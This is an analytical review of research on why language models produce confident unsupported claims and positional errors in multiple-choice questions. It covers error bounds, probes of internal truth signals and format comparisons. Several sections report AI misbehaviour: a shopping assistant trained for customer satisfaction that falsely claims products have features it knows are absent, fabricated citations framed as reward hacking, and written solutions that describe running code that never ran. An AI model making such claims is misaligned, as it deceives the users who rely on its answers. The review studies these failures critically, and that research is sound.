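Kalai and colleagues analyze mathematically how many errors a model must make after pretraining, even if every statement in its training data is valid. They use the model's probabilities to classify statements as valid or not. If the probabilities separate valid statements from errors poorly, the model must also generate many errors.

Let V be the set of valid responses and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for their sizes. Abstentions count as valid. The test for the judge is half valid responses, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half errors, drawn at random from E. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. Theorem 1 is then

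error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates a response in E. The misclassification rate is the share of the test that the judge gets wrong. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong responses than right ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the responses it accepts and those responses' share of the training data.

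The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. If the judge accepts an error, the model must generate that error with probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, so an accepted error adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. If the judge rejects valid responses, the model assigns each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. But a calibrated model assigns rejected responses the same total probability as they have in the training data, so any of that probability not assigned to valid responses must go to errors.

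Take a single question about a birthday. The training distribution always contains the right date, but the model has no information about it and gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. There are 364 possible errors and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". The model's probability for each date is 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It gets all the errors right and all the valid examples wrong, for a misclassification rate of one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem gives a minimum error rate of

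2 × 0.5 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it gives a probability of 1 to a response that never occurs in the training distribution for this question. This makes δ equal to 1, and the bound falls below zero. A model can therefore avoid errors by being miscalibrated in this sense. But if δ is not zero, the model could reduce its loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted responses up or down together, so ordinary pretraining should keep δ small.

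### Facts that appear once

Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model can work out how to spell a new word from similar words, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, sr, which is the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once in the data. With N training examples, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability,

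error rate ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. The bound builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If many items in a sample have appeared only once, then many others have probably not appeared at all, and the share of single appearances estimates how often the next item will be new. A model has no basis for choosing an answer to a new question of this kind.

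The simple version of the theorem is that if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full version has extra terms, which lower this minimum substantially if the data set is small. With 100 million examples and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18%. With one million it is about 8%, and with 10,000 the theorem guarantees nothing.

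The proofs also connect this theory to the blind guess. Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner whose error rate nearly matches the bound. The learner memorises every answer in the training data. On a question it has not seen, it abstains at the same rate as in the training distribution and otherwise picks an answer at random.

For multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no abstention, there is a simpler bound with no calibration term:

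error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × (lowest possible misclassification rate)

where C is the number of options. If the model's probabilities cannot separate right from wrong any better than a coin toss, the misclassification rate is one half, and with four options the error rate is at least 75%. That is exactly the error rate of a random guess. It is also the error rate of a model that always chooses A on a test with evenly spread answers. The same theory thus covers guesses in both formats, but it makes no prediction about which letter a model will favour.

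### How far the theory reaches

These bounds hold only under several assumptions. The bound for single facts treats each answer as random and independent of the others, with only one way to write it. Real facts are less arbitrary, since a person's first name is some evidence of when they were born. The theorems also assume that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect messier conditions to increase errors, but the theorems do not prove this.

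A more serious objection is that people use chatbots that have been trained further after pretraining. This training can teach a model to abstain, which makes it miscalibrated in the theorem's sense, so the theorem no longer guarantees errors. The paper accepts this and says that aligned models "should not hallucinate and hence should be poorly calibrated". It attributes the remaining errors largely to tests that reward guessing. The theorem therefore explains why pretraining pushes models towards guessing, but does not show that any particular chatbot must guess.

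Invented citations are hard to explain on this view. Books and articles usually appear many times in training data, in reference lists and on authors' web pages, so few should be singletons. Models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing citations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store a catalogue. That may be right, but it is a different cause from never having seen the fact.

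The bounds also count false answers, not unsupported ones, so a lucky guess at a birthday counts as valid.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship on very simple models that predict each item in a sequence from the one before. They trained the models on 10,000 film records, each listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year, and varied the share of records that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false records in the models' output rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay below the singleton rate.

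The direction of the result fits the theory, but such simple models can also make errors by joining parts of two true records. This becomes easier as the number of different records grows, so singletons may not account for the whole rise. Miao and Kearns treat the bound as a guide and do not check it as an exact inequality. They also report a positive relationship in fine-tuned language models. Deliberately miscalibrating models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples reduced false output by up to 40%, as expected if calibration is part of the problem.

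### Position matters more when the model is unsure

If positional errors are guesses, they should become more common as questions become harder to answer. Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino tested this in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering* (2025) with 7,609 Italian questions, each with two options. At the lowest level of uncertainty, the model saw a passage that contained the answer. At the middle level, they removed the passage. At the highest level, they also replaced both options with irrelevant ones and arbitrarily treated one as correct. They ran every question with the options in both orders.

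The table shows how many points higher a model scored when the "correct" option came first than when it came second. A negative number means the model did better when that option came second.

| Model | Passage shown | No passage | Both options irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 37.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 3.3 | −17.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2.1 | 15.3 | 35.4 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.7 | −6.9 | −26.6 |
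| Phi-4-14B | 1.1 | −12.4 | 41.7 |

The average gap, ignoring sign, grows from about 3 points to 15 and then 35. Labruna and colleagues call this growth exponential, but three levels are too few to establish that. Some of Llama's gap without the passage comes from invalid replies, which were four times as common when the wrong option came first. At the highest level, up to a quarter of replies from some models were invalid. Labruna and colleagues suspect that models were often rejecting both options, which is closer to abstaining than to a positional error.

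The growth fits both the common-cause view and the format view. In the earlier PriDe example, a fixed prior of 70% for A outweighed a 60% belief in the text at B. If a passage raised that belief to 95%, the same model would choose B. The prior matters more without the passage only because the model has less knowledge to outweigh it. Uncertainty would then reveal a positional prior that already existed.

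But a fixed prior for each model cannot explain why the bias changes sign. Without the passage, Phi-4 favoured the second option, but with two irrelevant options it strongly favoured the first. On another test, where models had to pick the more persuasive of two Reddit replies, all five favoured the second. Gemma scored 82.3% when the better reply came second and 30.2% when it came first. What models fall back on seems to depend on the task and on what the options contain, much as Cacioli found with nonsense questions.

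Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built a fallback into a statistical model of 189 language models answering 31,554 multiple-choice questions. Each language model has an estimated ability and each question an estimated difficulty. These set a weight, G, between 0 and 1:

G = σ(w₀ − κ × (ability − difficulty))

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and w₀ and κ are constants estimated from the data. The predicted answer combines a preference based on the options' content, with weight 1 − G, and the language model's fallback pattern over positions, with weight G. If w₀ is 0 and κ is 1, a model whose ability is two units above the question's difficulty has a G of 0.12, and a model two units below has a G of 0.88.

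The researchers did not allow κ to be negative, so they assumed that fallback grows with difficulty, and this result is not evidence for it. The better test is whether the fallback term improves predictions, and it hardly does. The full model correctly predicted 70.70% of unseen answers, compared with 70.54% without the fallback term.

Another result from the same study is hard to reconcile with blind guessing. Fei and colleagues could rank language models by ability almost as well from their wrong answers alone as from all their answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. If wrong answers were mostly guesses that ignored the content, they would contain much less information about ability. Weaker and stronger models evidently tend to choose different wrong options, which suggests that many errors reflect partial knowledge.

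### Agreement about things that do not exist

The clearest sign that fallback answers have content comes from questions about invented concepts. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families invent concepts, write 8,840 multiple-choice questions about them, and mark an answer to each as correct. One question was about which two particles take part in the nonexistent "Peterson interaction". The models then answered one another's questions.

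When the models answered, they matched the marked answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When the question's writer first wrote a paragraph about the concept, agreement rose to 86%, although the answering model never saw the paragraph. The researchers shuffled the options, so a shared preference for one letter cannot explain the agreement.

Some of the models' success came from clues in the wording. In questions based on a paragraph, the marked answer was often the longest, and the researchers scored about 55% on a sample of these questions. But the models scored much higher than the researchers, and higher than they could have by always choosing the longest option. Larger models from before ChatGPT, such as GPT-NeoX 20B, scored close to chance, while recent small ones did not. Zhou and colleagues think overlapping training data is the most likely cause.

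They also removed the options, had four GPT models answer in their own words, and used GPT-4o to compare each reply with the original options. The replies still resembled those options far more than unrelated answers would, and the resemblance was again stronger for questions based on a paragraph. This is some of the best evidence for a common cause, because the same questions produced similar unfounded answers in both formats. However, the replies showed only a preference for certain content. They could not show a preference for a position, because there were no options to choose from.

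These results also show that many fallbacks are not completely blind. Kang and colleagues defined a blind guess that is the same for every unfamiliar question. In *Shared Imagination*, the answers depended heavily on the question, even though no real knowledge could have settled it. A model seems to rely on associations with the question's wording, and perhaps chooses something like a fixed letter only when those associations do not favour any option.

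Agreement generally rose when the options stayed in the question writer's original order, by as much as 10 points when a model answered its own questions, which hints at a positional effect. Tang and colleagues found that models tend to put correct answers in certain positions when they write questions. A model might favour the same positions when it answers, but Zhou and colleagues did not test that explanation, and both tasks involve lists of options rather than free text.

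### What a common cause would predict

If missing knowledge triggers both errors, a model that changes its answer to a question when the options are reordered should also be more likely to invent an answer to that question in free text. Giving the model the relevant passage should reduce both errors, and so should training it to abstain on unfamiliar questions, ideally even when the training uses only one of the two formats. The format view predicts none of these links.

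Blind guessing can also produce an even spread over the letters, as the first of the two MMLU runs showed. The common-cause view therefore does not predict that a model with a strong positional lean will make many unsupported claims. It is compatible with GPT-5 scoring nearly the same on shuffled and unshuffled law-school questions and also inventing a meaning for PGGB. So response-position entropy would predict unsupported claims poorly even if the two errors had the same trigger.

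None of these experiments tests the stronger claim that the positional prior itself carries over into prose. One test would be to take the model that learned to answer B or C on unfamiliar questions and ask it those questions without options. If the two formats share only a trigger, its free-text errors should look like those of the model trained on evenly spread letters. If its prose differed systematically, the preference for B and C would have had an effect beyond multiple-choice answers. Kang and colleagues used different models for MMLU and TriviaQA, so their results cannot distinguish these possibilities.

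## The view that models fail to express uncertainty they have

The guessing view explains why a model produces an answer when it lacks the knowledge, but leaves open whether anything inside the model distinguishes a guess from a well-grounded answer. Other researchers argue that something often does, and that the model's answer omits this information. If they are right, a chatbot that invents a mayor who opened the town library may contain a usable sign that it has no information about the opening, yet still state the claim without a hedge.

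A model may lack the answer but have an internal signal of doubt, or it may have the right answer and still give a wrong one. In both cases, missing knowledge at most partly explains the unsupported claim.

### Asking a model about its own answers

The early evidence comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the models were trained only to predict text, not to act as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated, so an option they gave a 70% probability was right about 70% of the time.

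Free-text answers have too many possible wordings for this method. Kadavath and colleagues therefore had the model answer first, then showed it the answer and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. They called the probability the model assigned to A "P(True)". Answers to which the 52-billion-parameter model gave a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) mostly stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated.

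P(True) also turns a free-text answer into a multiple-choice question with two options, so a preference for the letter A would raise P(True). A constant preference would harm calibration but not change how the answers are ranked.

In another experiment, Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer correctly. On new trivia questions it scored 0.864, which is the chance that it ranks a question the model can usually answer above one it usually can't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. After training only on trivia, the same output scored 0.928 on arithmetic but 0.624 on school maths word problems. This training adjusted the whole model, so the result shows that a model can learn to predict its own failures, but not that the signal was there before this training. The extra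 output may also have learned which questions are hard for any model. When they compared two models with different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other model's.

Training a model to be an assistant, which rewards answers that people like, made the model's probabilities look badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature to 2.5 mostly fixed this on three tests, which suggests that the training had distorted the scale of the model's confidence more than it had destroyed the information about which answers were likely to be right.

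The way models are trained and tested may also explain why they leave uncertainty out of their answers. OpenAI blames training and tests that reward guessing. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) cites earlier findings that deployed models rarely express uncertainty even when wrong, and that the human preferences used in training are biased against hedged text.

### Reading correctness from activations

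Other researchers look for the signal in a model's activations, using probes like those Wong and colleagues used to find a model's chosen option. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cites an earlier study that used probes on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Those probes predicted whether an answer was right from the activations at the tokens that contained it, with scores of 0.83 to 0.95.

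*Inside-Out* (2025) compared what models encode with what they express. It scored candidate answers to factual questions using either the model's activations or its token probabilities. The scores from activations ranked right answers above wrong ones more often. In an extreme case, the right answer had the highest score from activations, although the model was very unlikely to write it even once in repeated attempts.

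Some of the knowledge that a probe finds inside a model can also be read from the model's output scores. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether each conclusion followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time and was right 50% of the time, because half of the conclusions followed. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96. The margin between the model's output scores for YES and NO did nearly as well, at 0.89.

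Suppose this margin is about 6 for valid conclusions and about 4 for invalid ones. The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so it always answers YES. A cut-off of 5 would separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. In the experiment, moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage over the margin was only 0.008.

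This bias toward YES or NO is the same kind of fault as the bias toward certain option letters, A to D, that PriDe corrects. When a model has to choose between fixed labels, much of what looks like unexpressed knowledge may therefore be the distortion that the format view already describes.

Free text has no single cut-off to move, but a probe applied to it can seem to detect hidden knowledge when it is only detecting wording that anyone could see. Villuri and colleagues found that ten features of the visible answer predicted correctness on new tasks at least as well as probes did.

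Probes also carry over poorly from one kind of falsehood to another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 when the training and test statements were of the same kind, but probes for ordinary factual truth failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them, so some shared signal exists. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* found that a general truthfulness probe on Tülu-3-8B scored 0.434 on citations, slightly below chance, although the model's activations did contain a separate signal of fabrication. Invented citations are typical confident unsupported claims, so this failure is a serious problem for using a single probe to detect all such claims.

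It is also unclear what a successful probe detects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained some models on right answers and others on wrong ones. Probes could tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, but rewording the questions lowered their scores to near chance.

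### Known names and the default refusal

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers have to change the signal and see how the output changes. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) ran this test on Gemma 2 2B, using directions in the activations that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Strengthening one direction made the model refuse questions about familiar names, and strengthening the other made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The directions came from the model without chat training, so chat training had apparently made use of an existing signal.

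In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They followed the connections between active features in the copy, then checked the important ones by changing features in the original model.

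Lindsey and colleagues tested a model on which sport Michael Batkin plays. Outside the chat format, the model completed a sentence about his sport with "pickleball". As an assistant, it apologised and answered that it had no record of a sports figure with that name. A group of "can't answer" features was active, apparently by default in any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened it. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed this group, and the model answered basketball. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport.

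The same mechanism seems to explain a real error. When the model was asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. The known-name and known-answer features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough produced a refusal. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and a co-author of the study, the model responded that it had no reliable information.

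The Karpathy error only partly fits this view. The model had a working way to decline, but recognising the name switched it off. A familiar name doesn't reliably indicate that the model knows a particular paper, so the internal signal was itself misleading, and expressing it faithfully might not have helped much. The features were weaker than they had been for Jordan, though, and a model that expressed the difference might at least have hedged.

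Lindsey and colleagues' account of the mechanism is incomplete. They got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question.

### Indifference to the truth

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a model's statements can be entirely independent of its internal estimate of the truth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" to mean speech made without regard for whether it is true. Unlike a liar, who must keep track of the truth to contradict it, a bullshitter has no need to track it. Later writers distinguish "soft" bullshit, which is indifference to the truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also conceals the speaker's aims.

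Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into a number. They asked a model multiple-choice questions and treated the probability it gave to a statement being true as its belief. They then compared this with what the model claimed in its ordinary answers:

bullshit index = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the average belief in statements the model claims are true, and μ₀ is the average belief in statements it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true. An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means claims and beliefs are unrelated.

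Take four statements in which a model has beliefs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Beliefs in the statements it claims are true | r | Bullshit index |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

The second row shows systematic lying, which has a low index because the claims still depend on the beliefs. In the last row, the claims still follow the beliefs exactly, but with a lower cut-off, and the index is twice as high as in the first row. This is a weakness of the measure, because it does not separate indifference from readiness to say yes. The index is undefined if a model claims that every statement is true.

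Liang and colleagues used it to study training from human feedback in two small models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each model played a shopping assistant for a customer who wanted a product with a certain feature. The assistant's private information about the cheapest product confirmed the feature, ruled it out or did not mention it. The table shows how often the assistant claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction.

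| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Llama-2-7B before | Llama-2-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| Not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% | 22.3% | 79.1% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 18.8% | 70.9% |

The middle row is close to a direct count of confident unsupported claims, since the assistant had no information about the feature. In one example, a customer asked for an OLED television, but the panel type of two sets was missing. Llama-2-7B noted the missing information before the training, but afterwards it wrote that both sets could deliver superior picture quality with deeper blacks.

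The bullshit index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues concluded that the models had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. Some of the rise may reflect the much larger number of positive claims. But missing knowledge can't explain the bottom row, because the prompt told the assistant that the feature was absent. The experiment is strong evidence that a reward for pleasing customers can produce confident false claims, but weaker evidence about commercial chatbots, whose developers also reward other qualities.

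Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but these figures are hard to interpret. They come only from scenarios in which the truth was unfavourable, so the models' beliefs may have varied too little to show any correlation. The indices also do not match the published correlations. For GPT-4o-mini, the published correlation is −0.48, but the formula requires −0.048 or 0.048 to give an index of 0.952.

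### Errors without visible doubt

If models merely fail to express their doubts, their wrong answers should show signs of uncertainty somewhere. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers without such signs. They collected trivia questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then put each question after a short passage of unrelated text. In one version, a child asked for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob were taking a hard test, and the prompt contained deliberate spelling mistakes and advice to guess rather than leave a question blank.

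The model now got some of these questions wrong. Simhi and colleagues measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and how closely repeated answers agreed in meaning. For each measure, they chose the cut-off that best separated right answers from these errors. In Mistral 7B and its instruction-trained version, certainty was still above the cut-off for 10% to 40% of the errors. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters gave similar results.

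In one comparison, the sets of high-certainty errors from the two prompts overlapped by 28%, against 5% for same-sized random sets of errors, so these errors were not just noise. Instruction training also seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of the original Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained model's errors had one of at least 0.9.

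Like the errors in *HACK*, these errors count against the guessing view. They count equally against the idea of unexpressed doubt, since the outputs showed little doubt. Many of the errors remained even when a rule made the models abstain at low certainty. Simhi and colleagues deliberately provoked the errors, so the percentages do not show how common the problem is in ordinary use. The study also measured certainty only from outputs, so the activations could still contain a signal like the one *Inside-Out* found.

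### When the signal changes during a conversation

A signal in the activations is useful only if it means the same thing across contexts, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that it may not. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers to basic yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. The probe worked well when the prompt contained only the question. But after a few exchanges in which the user declared an "opposite day" and the model gave reversed answers, the probe rated false answers as more factual than true ones.

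That might only show that the probe had learned which answer the model should give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training, so that it had to identify the true answer whether or not the model was supposed to give it. They then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious, and another in which the model ended up describing itself as a god. The probe still worked on basic science questions, but its ratings reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. When two copies of a model argued for and against their own consciousness, the ratings switched back and forth with each turn. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. The same conversations changed the ratings somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and only a little in the 4-billion version.

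Lampinen and colleagues think the activations adapt to the role the model is playing. If so, a fixed probe could classify a false claim as factual because the claim suits the role. They tested only a few conversations, most of them unusual, and they read the activations after the model had received the answer. A single question about a library is unlikely to change the activations in this way. A long conversation that builds on an invented claim might, but they did not test one.

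### What better expression should change

If models have uncertainty that they fail to express, the same internal signal of uncertainty should be present whether or not the prompt lists options. On questions where the signal is strong, a model should make more positional errors when it has options and more unsupported claims when it does not. Kadavath and colleagues found usable signals in both formats but did not make this comparison. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it tested probes for the truth of plain statements on multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The overview in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) notes that some truth signals carry over to question answering, while others depend strongly on the task or the instructions. None of this work links the signal to positional errors.

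Unexpressed doubt also does not explain why a model that has to choose would favour a particular letter, which still requires an explanation such as a letter prior or a blind guess. Letting the model reject the options may not help much. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", even their largest model chose it too rarely.

The view also predicts that models would make fewer confident errors if they expressed their uncertainty better, even without gaining knowledge. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, tested this on short free-text answers. They estimated a model's internal uncertainty from how much its repeated answers to the same question differed in meaning, and used a judge model to rate how much doubt the answers expressed. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between the two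 measures was 0.59 on TriviaQA but only 0.05 on PopQA, another set of factual questions.

They then found a direction in the activations that controls expressed doubt, by subtracting the average activations for confidently answered questions from the average for hesitantly answered ones. When they detected a likely error, they changed the activations as follows:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

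where α is the internal uncertainty minus the expressed uncertainty, or zero if the model already expresses enough doubt. Across three sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B's confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% of all answers. Most of the change came from abstention, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and only 3.4% of answers were wrong but hedged. Right answers fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%. Over all four models in the study, confident errors fell by about 30% on average.

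The change supplied no new facts, so the result supports the prediction. But Ji and colleagues also tried random directions, and these helped too. On the NQ-Open questions, confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with a random direction and to 26.2% with the real one. On TriviaQA, they fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with a random direction and to 19.0% with the real one, so most of the benefit there may have come from disturbing the model whenever it was likely to be wrong. The method also relies on repeated answers that disagree, so it would miss errors like those Simhi and colleagues reported, in which a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

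## What happens when the answer options are removed

To test the three views' predictions, researchers have to ask a model the same questions with and without answer options. The guessing view also predicts that if a model answers a question wrong in its own words, it will pick roughly at random when given options.

### The same questions in both formats

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots, with web search switched on, using questions from the same day's BBC reports in six languages. Most of the study used five-option questions, but the researchers asked one day's questions both with and without the options, which gave 850 pairs of answers. Three judge models compared each free-text answer with the right one, and all three agreed on 805.

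The chatbots answered 86.9% of questions correctly with answer options and between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on the judge. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered only 100 of the 150 questions, to 22 for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model. The chatbots' ranking did not change.

Lucky guesses explain only part of the drop. If the chatbots had known the answers to 71% of the questions and guessed at random among five options on the rest, they would have scored about 77%. The other ten or so points of the drop therefore came from something else the options provided.

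Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models questions from 15 benchmarks, with and without answer options, and let the models reason step by step. A program graded the free-text answers, so the comparison covers only questions with answers that a program can check, such as numbers and short expressions. The researchers also removed questions that make no sense without a list, such as those containing "which of the following".

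Their measure of what options add, which they call exploitation, can be written as

exploitation = A_options − [A_free + (1 − A_free)/k]

where A_options and A_free are the accuracies with and without options, and k is the number of options. The part in brackets is the score a model would get by answering everything it could answer in free text and guessing evenly on the rest. With four options, a model that scores 90% with them and 60% without has an exploitation of 0.90 − (0.60 + 0.10) = 0.20, or 20 points. The news chatbots' ten points are the same quantity.

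Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with options than without them, before correcting for guessing. OpenAI's o3 must have been an exception, because it scored 77% without options and could have gained at most 23 points.

The answer options helped models partly through their wording. Qwen3-32B beat random guessing by 13 points even when it saw the options without the question. Reasoning models also sometimes worked out a slightly wrong answer and then picked the nearest option, but this happened in only about 23% of the cases in which they were right with options and wrong without them.

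The timing of the options mattered more. When models had to finish reasoning before they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores predicted their free-text scores well. The format view doesn't easily explain this, because the models still had to turn an answer into a letter at the end. That step seems to have lowered their scores only slightly, and most of the difference came from reading the options while reasoning. Molfese and colleagues' small models did sometimes name the right option but give the wrong letter. In these comparisons, though, options helped far more than they hurt.

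In another version of the test, the statement "No other option is correct" replaced the right answer on some questions and a wrong answer on the others. When the right answer was missing, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 chose this statement 58% of the time. Having a way to reject the other options therefore helped, but the model failed to use it on the remaining 42% of these questions.

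### When the answer is a calculation

In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two answer formats on 670 atmospheric science problems with four options each. Models either chose a letter or wrote a program whose output had to be within 5% of the right answer. The researchers ran three models in both formats and used published multiple-choice scores for three more.

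Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without. Some of that gap could come from strict grading or lucky guesses, so Ran and colleagues widened the grading tolerance to 20% and corrected the option scores for guessing. The gaps across the six models were still 20 to 39 points. Some answer keys were faulty, and without them the gaps fell to 12 to 27 points. On Raman and colleagues' measure, which uses a slightly different correction, these gaps are about 9 to 20 points.

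The responses show that picking the nearest option was part of the explanation here. Models often reached the same wrong number with and without options, and when options were given, they chose the closest one. In the clearest cases, the model stated that its computed value was not among the options but gave a letter anyway. This fits the view that models have usable signs of a problem but leave them out of their final answers.

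The study is less informative about prose because the models answered with code. However, when Ran and colleagues re-examined answers recorded for the original multiple-choice benchmark, they found solutions that described running code when no code appeared to have run. The original graders had counted these as ordinary calculation errors. Written reasoning in a multiple-choice answer can therefore contain confident unsupported claims, which graders will miss if they check only the letter.

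### Guessing a writer's age

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports the largest drop in accuracy and uses the smallest set of texts. The texts were three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old wrote formally about happiness having many interpretations, while the 45-year-old wanted season tickets for ice hockey. Six models first matched the texts to three labels giving each writer's age and sex. In separate sessions, they estimated the ages without labels. An estimate counted as right if it was within three years of the true age or was a range that included it.

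The table shows how often each model was right about the 17-year-old.

| Model | Choosing among three labels | Estimating the age |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 10% | 0% |

The model could learn from the labels that one of the writers was a teenager, and if it was sure about the other two, it could identify the third by elimination. Each figure comes from 17 to 42 sessions, all about one short text, so the exact percentages mean little beyond this case.

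The models in the bottom three rows did worse than random matching, which would be right a third of the time. They usually matched the formal text to the 28-year-old. Lee varied the order of the texts and labels, so a fixed preference for one position cannot explain this. The models seem to have associated formal writing with adulthood, which would also explain why none of their estimates came close to 17. If so, the same mistaken inference from the content caused the error in both formats.

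When matching, these three models made errors while reporting an average confidence of 73% to 88%. They made errors more often in the open-ended estimates, but Lee gives no confidence figures for those.

### Why a lower score is not a count of unsupported claims

In all these comparisons, models got fewer questions right without options. Options raise scores in ways unrelated to invention, so the lower scores don't show that the models invented more. Suppose a model has learned only that a town's library dates from between the world wars. If the options are 1874, 1931, 1968 and 2003, it can pick 1931 by elimination. Without the options, it has the same information but will probably get the year wrong.

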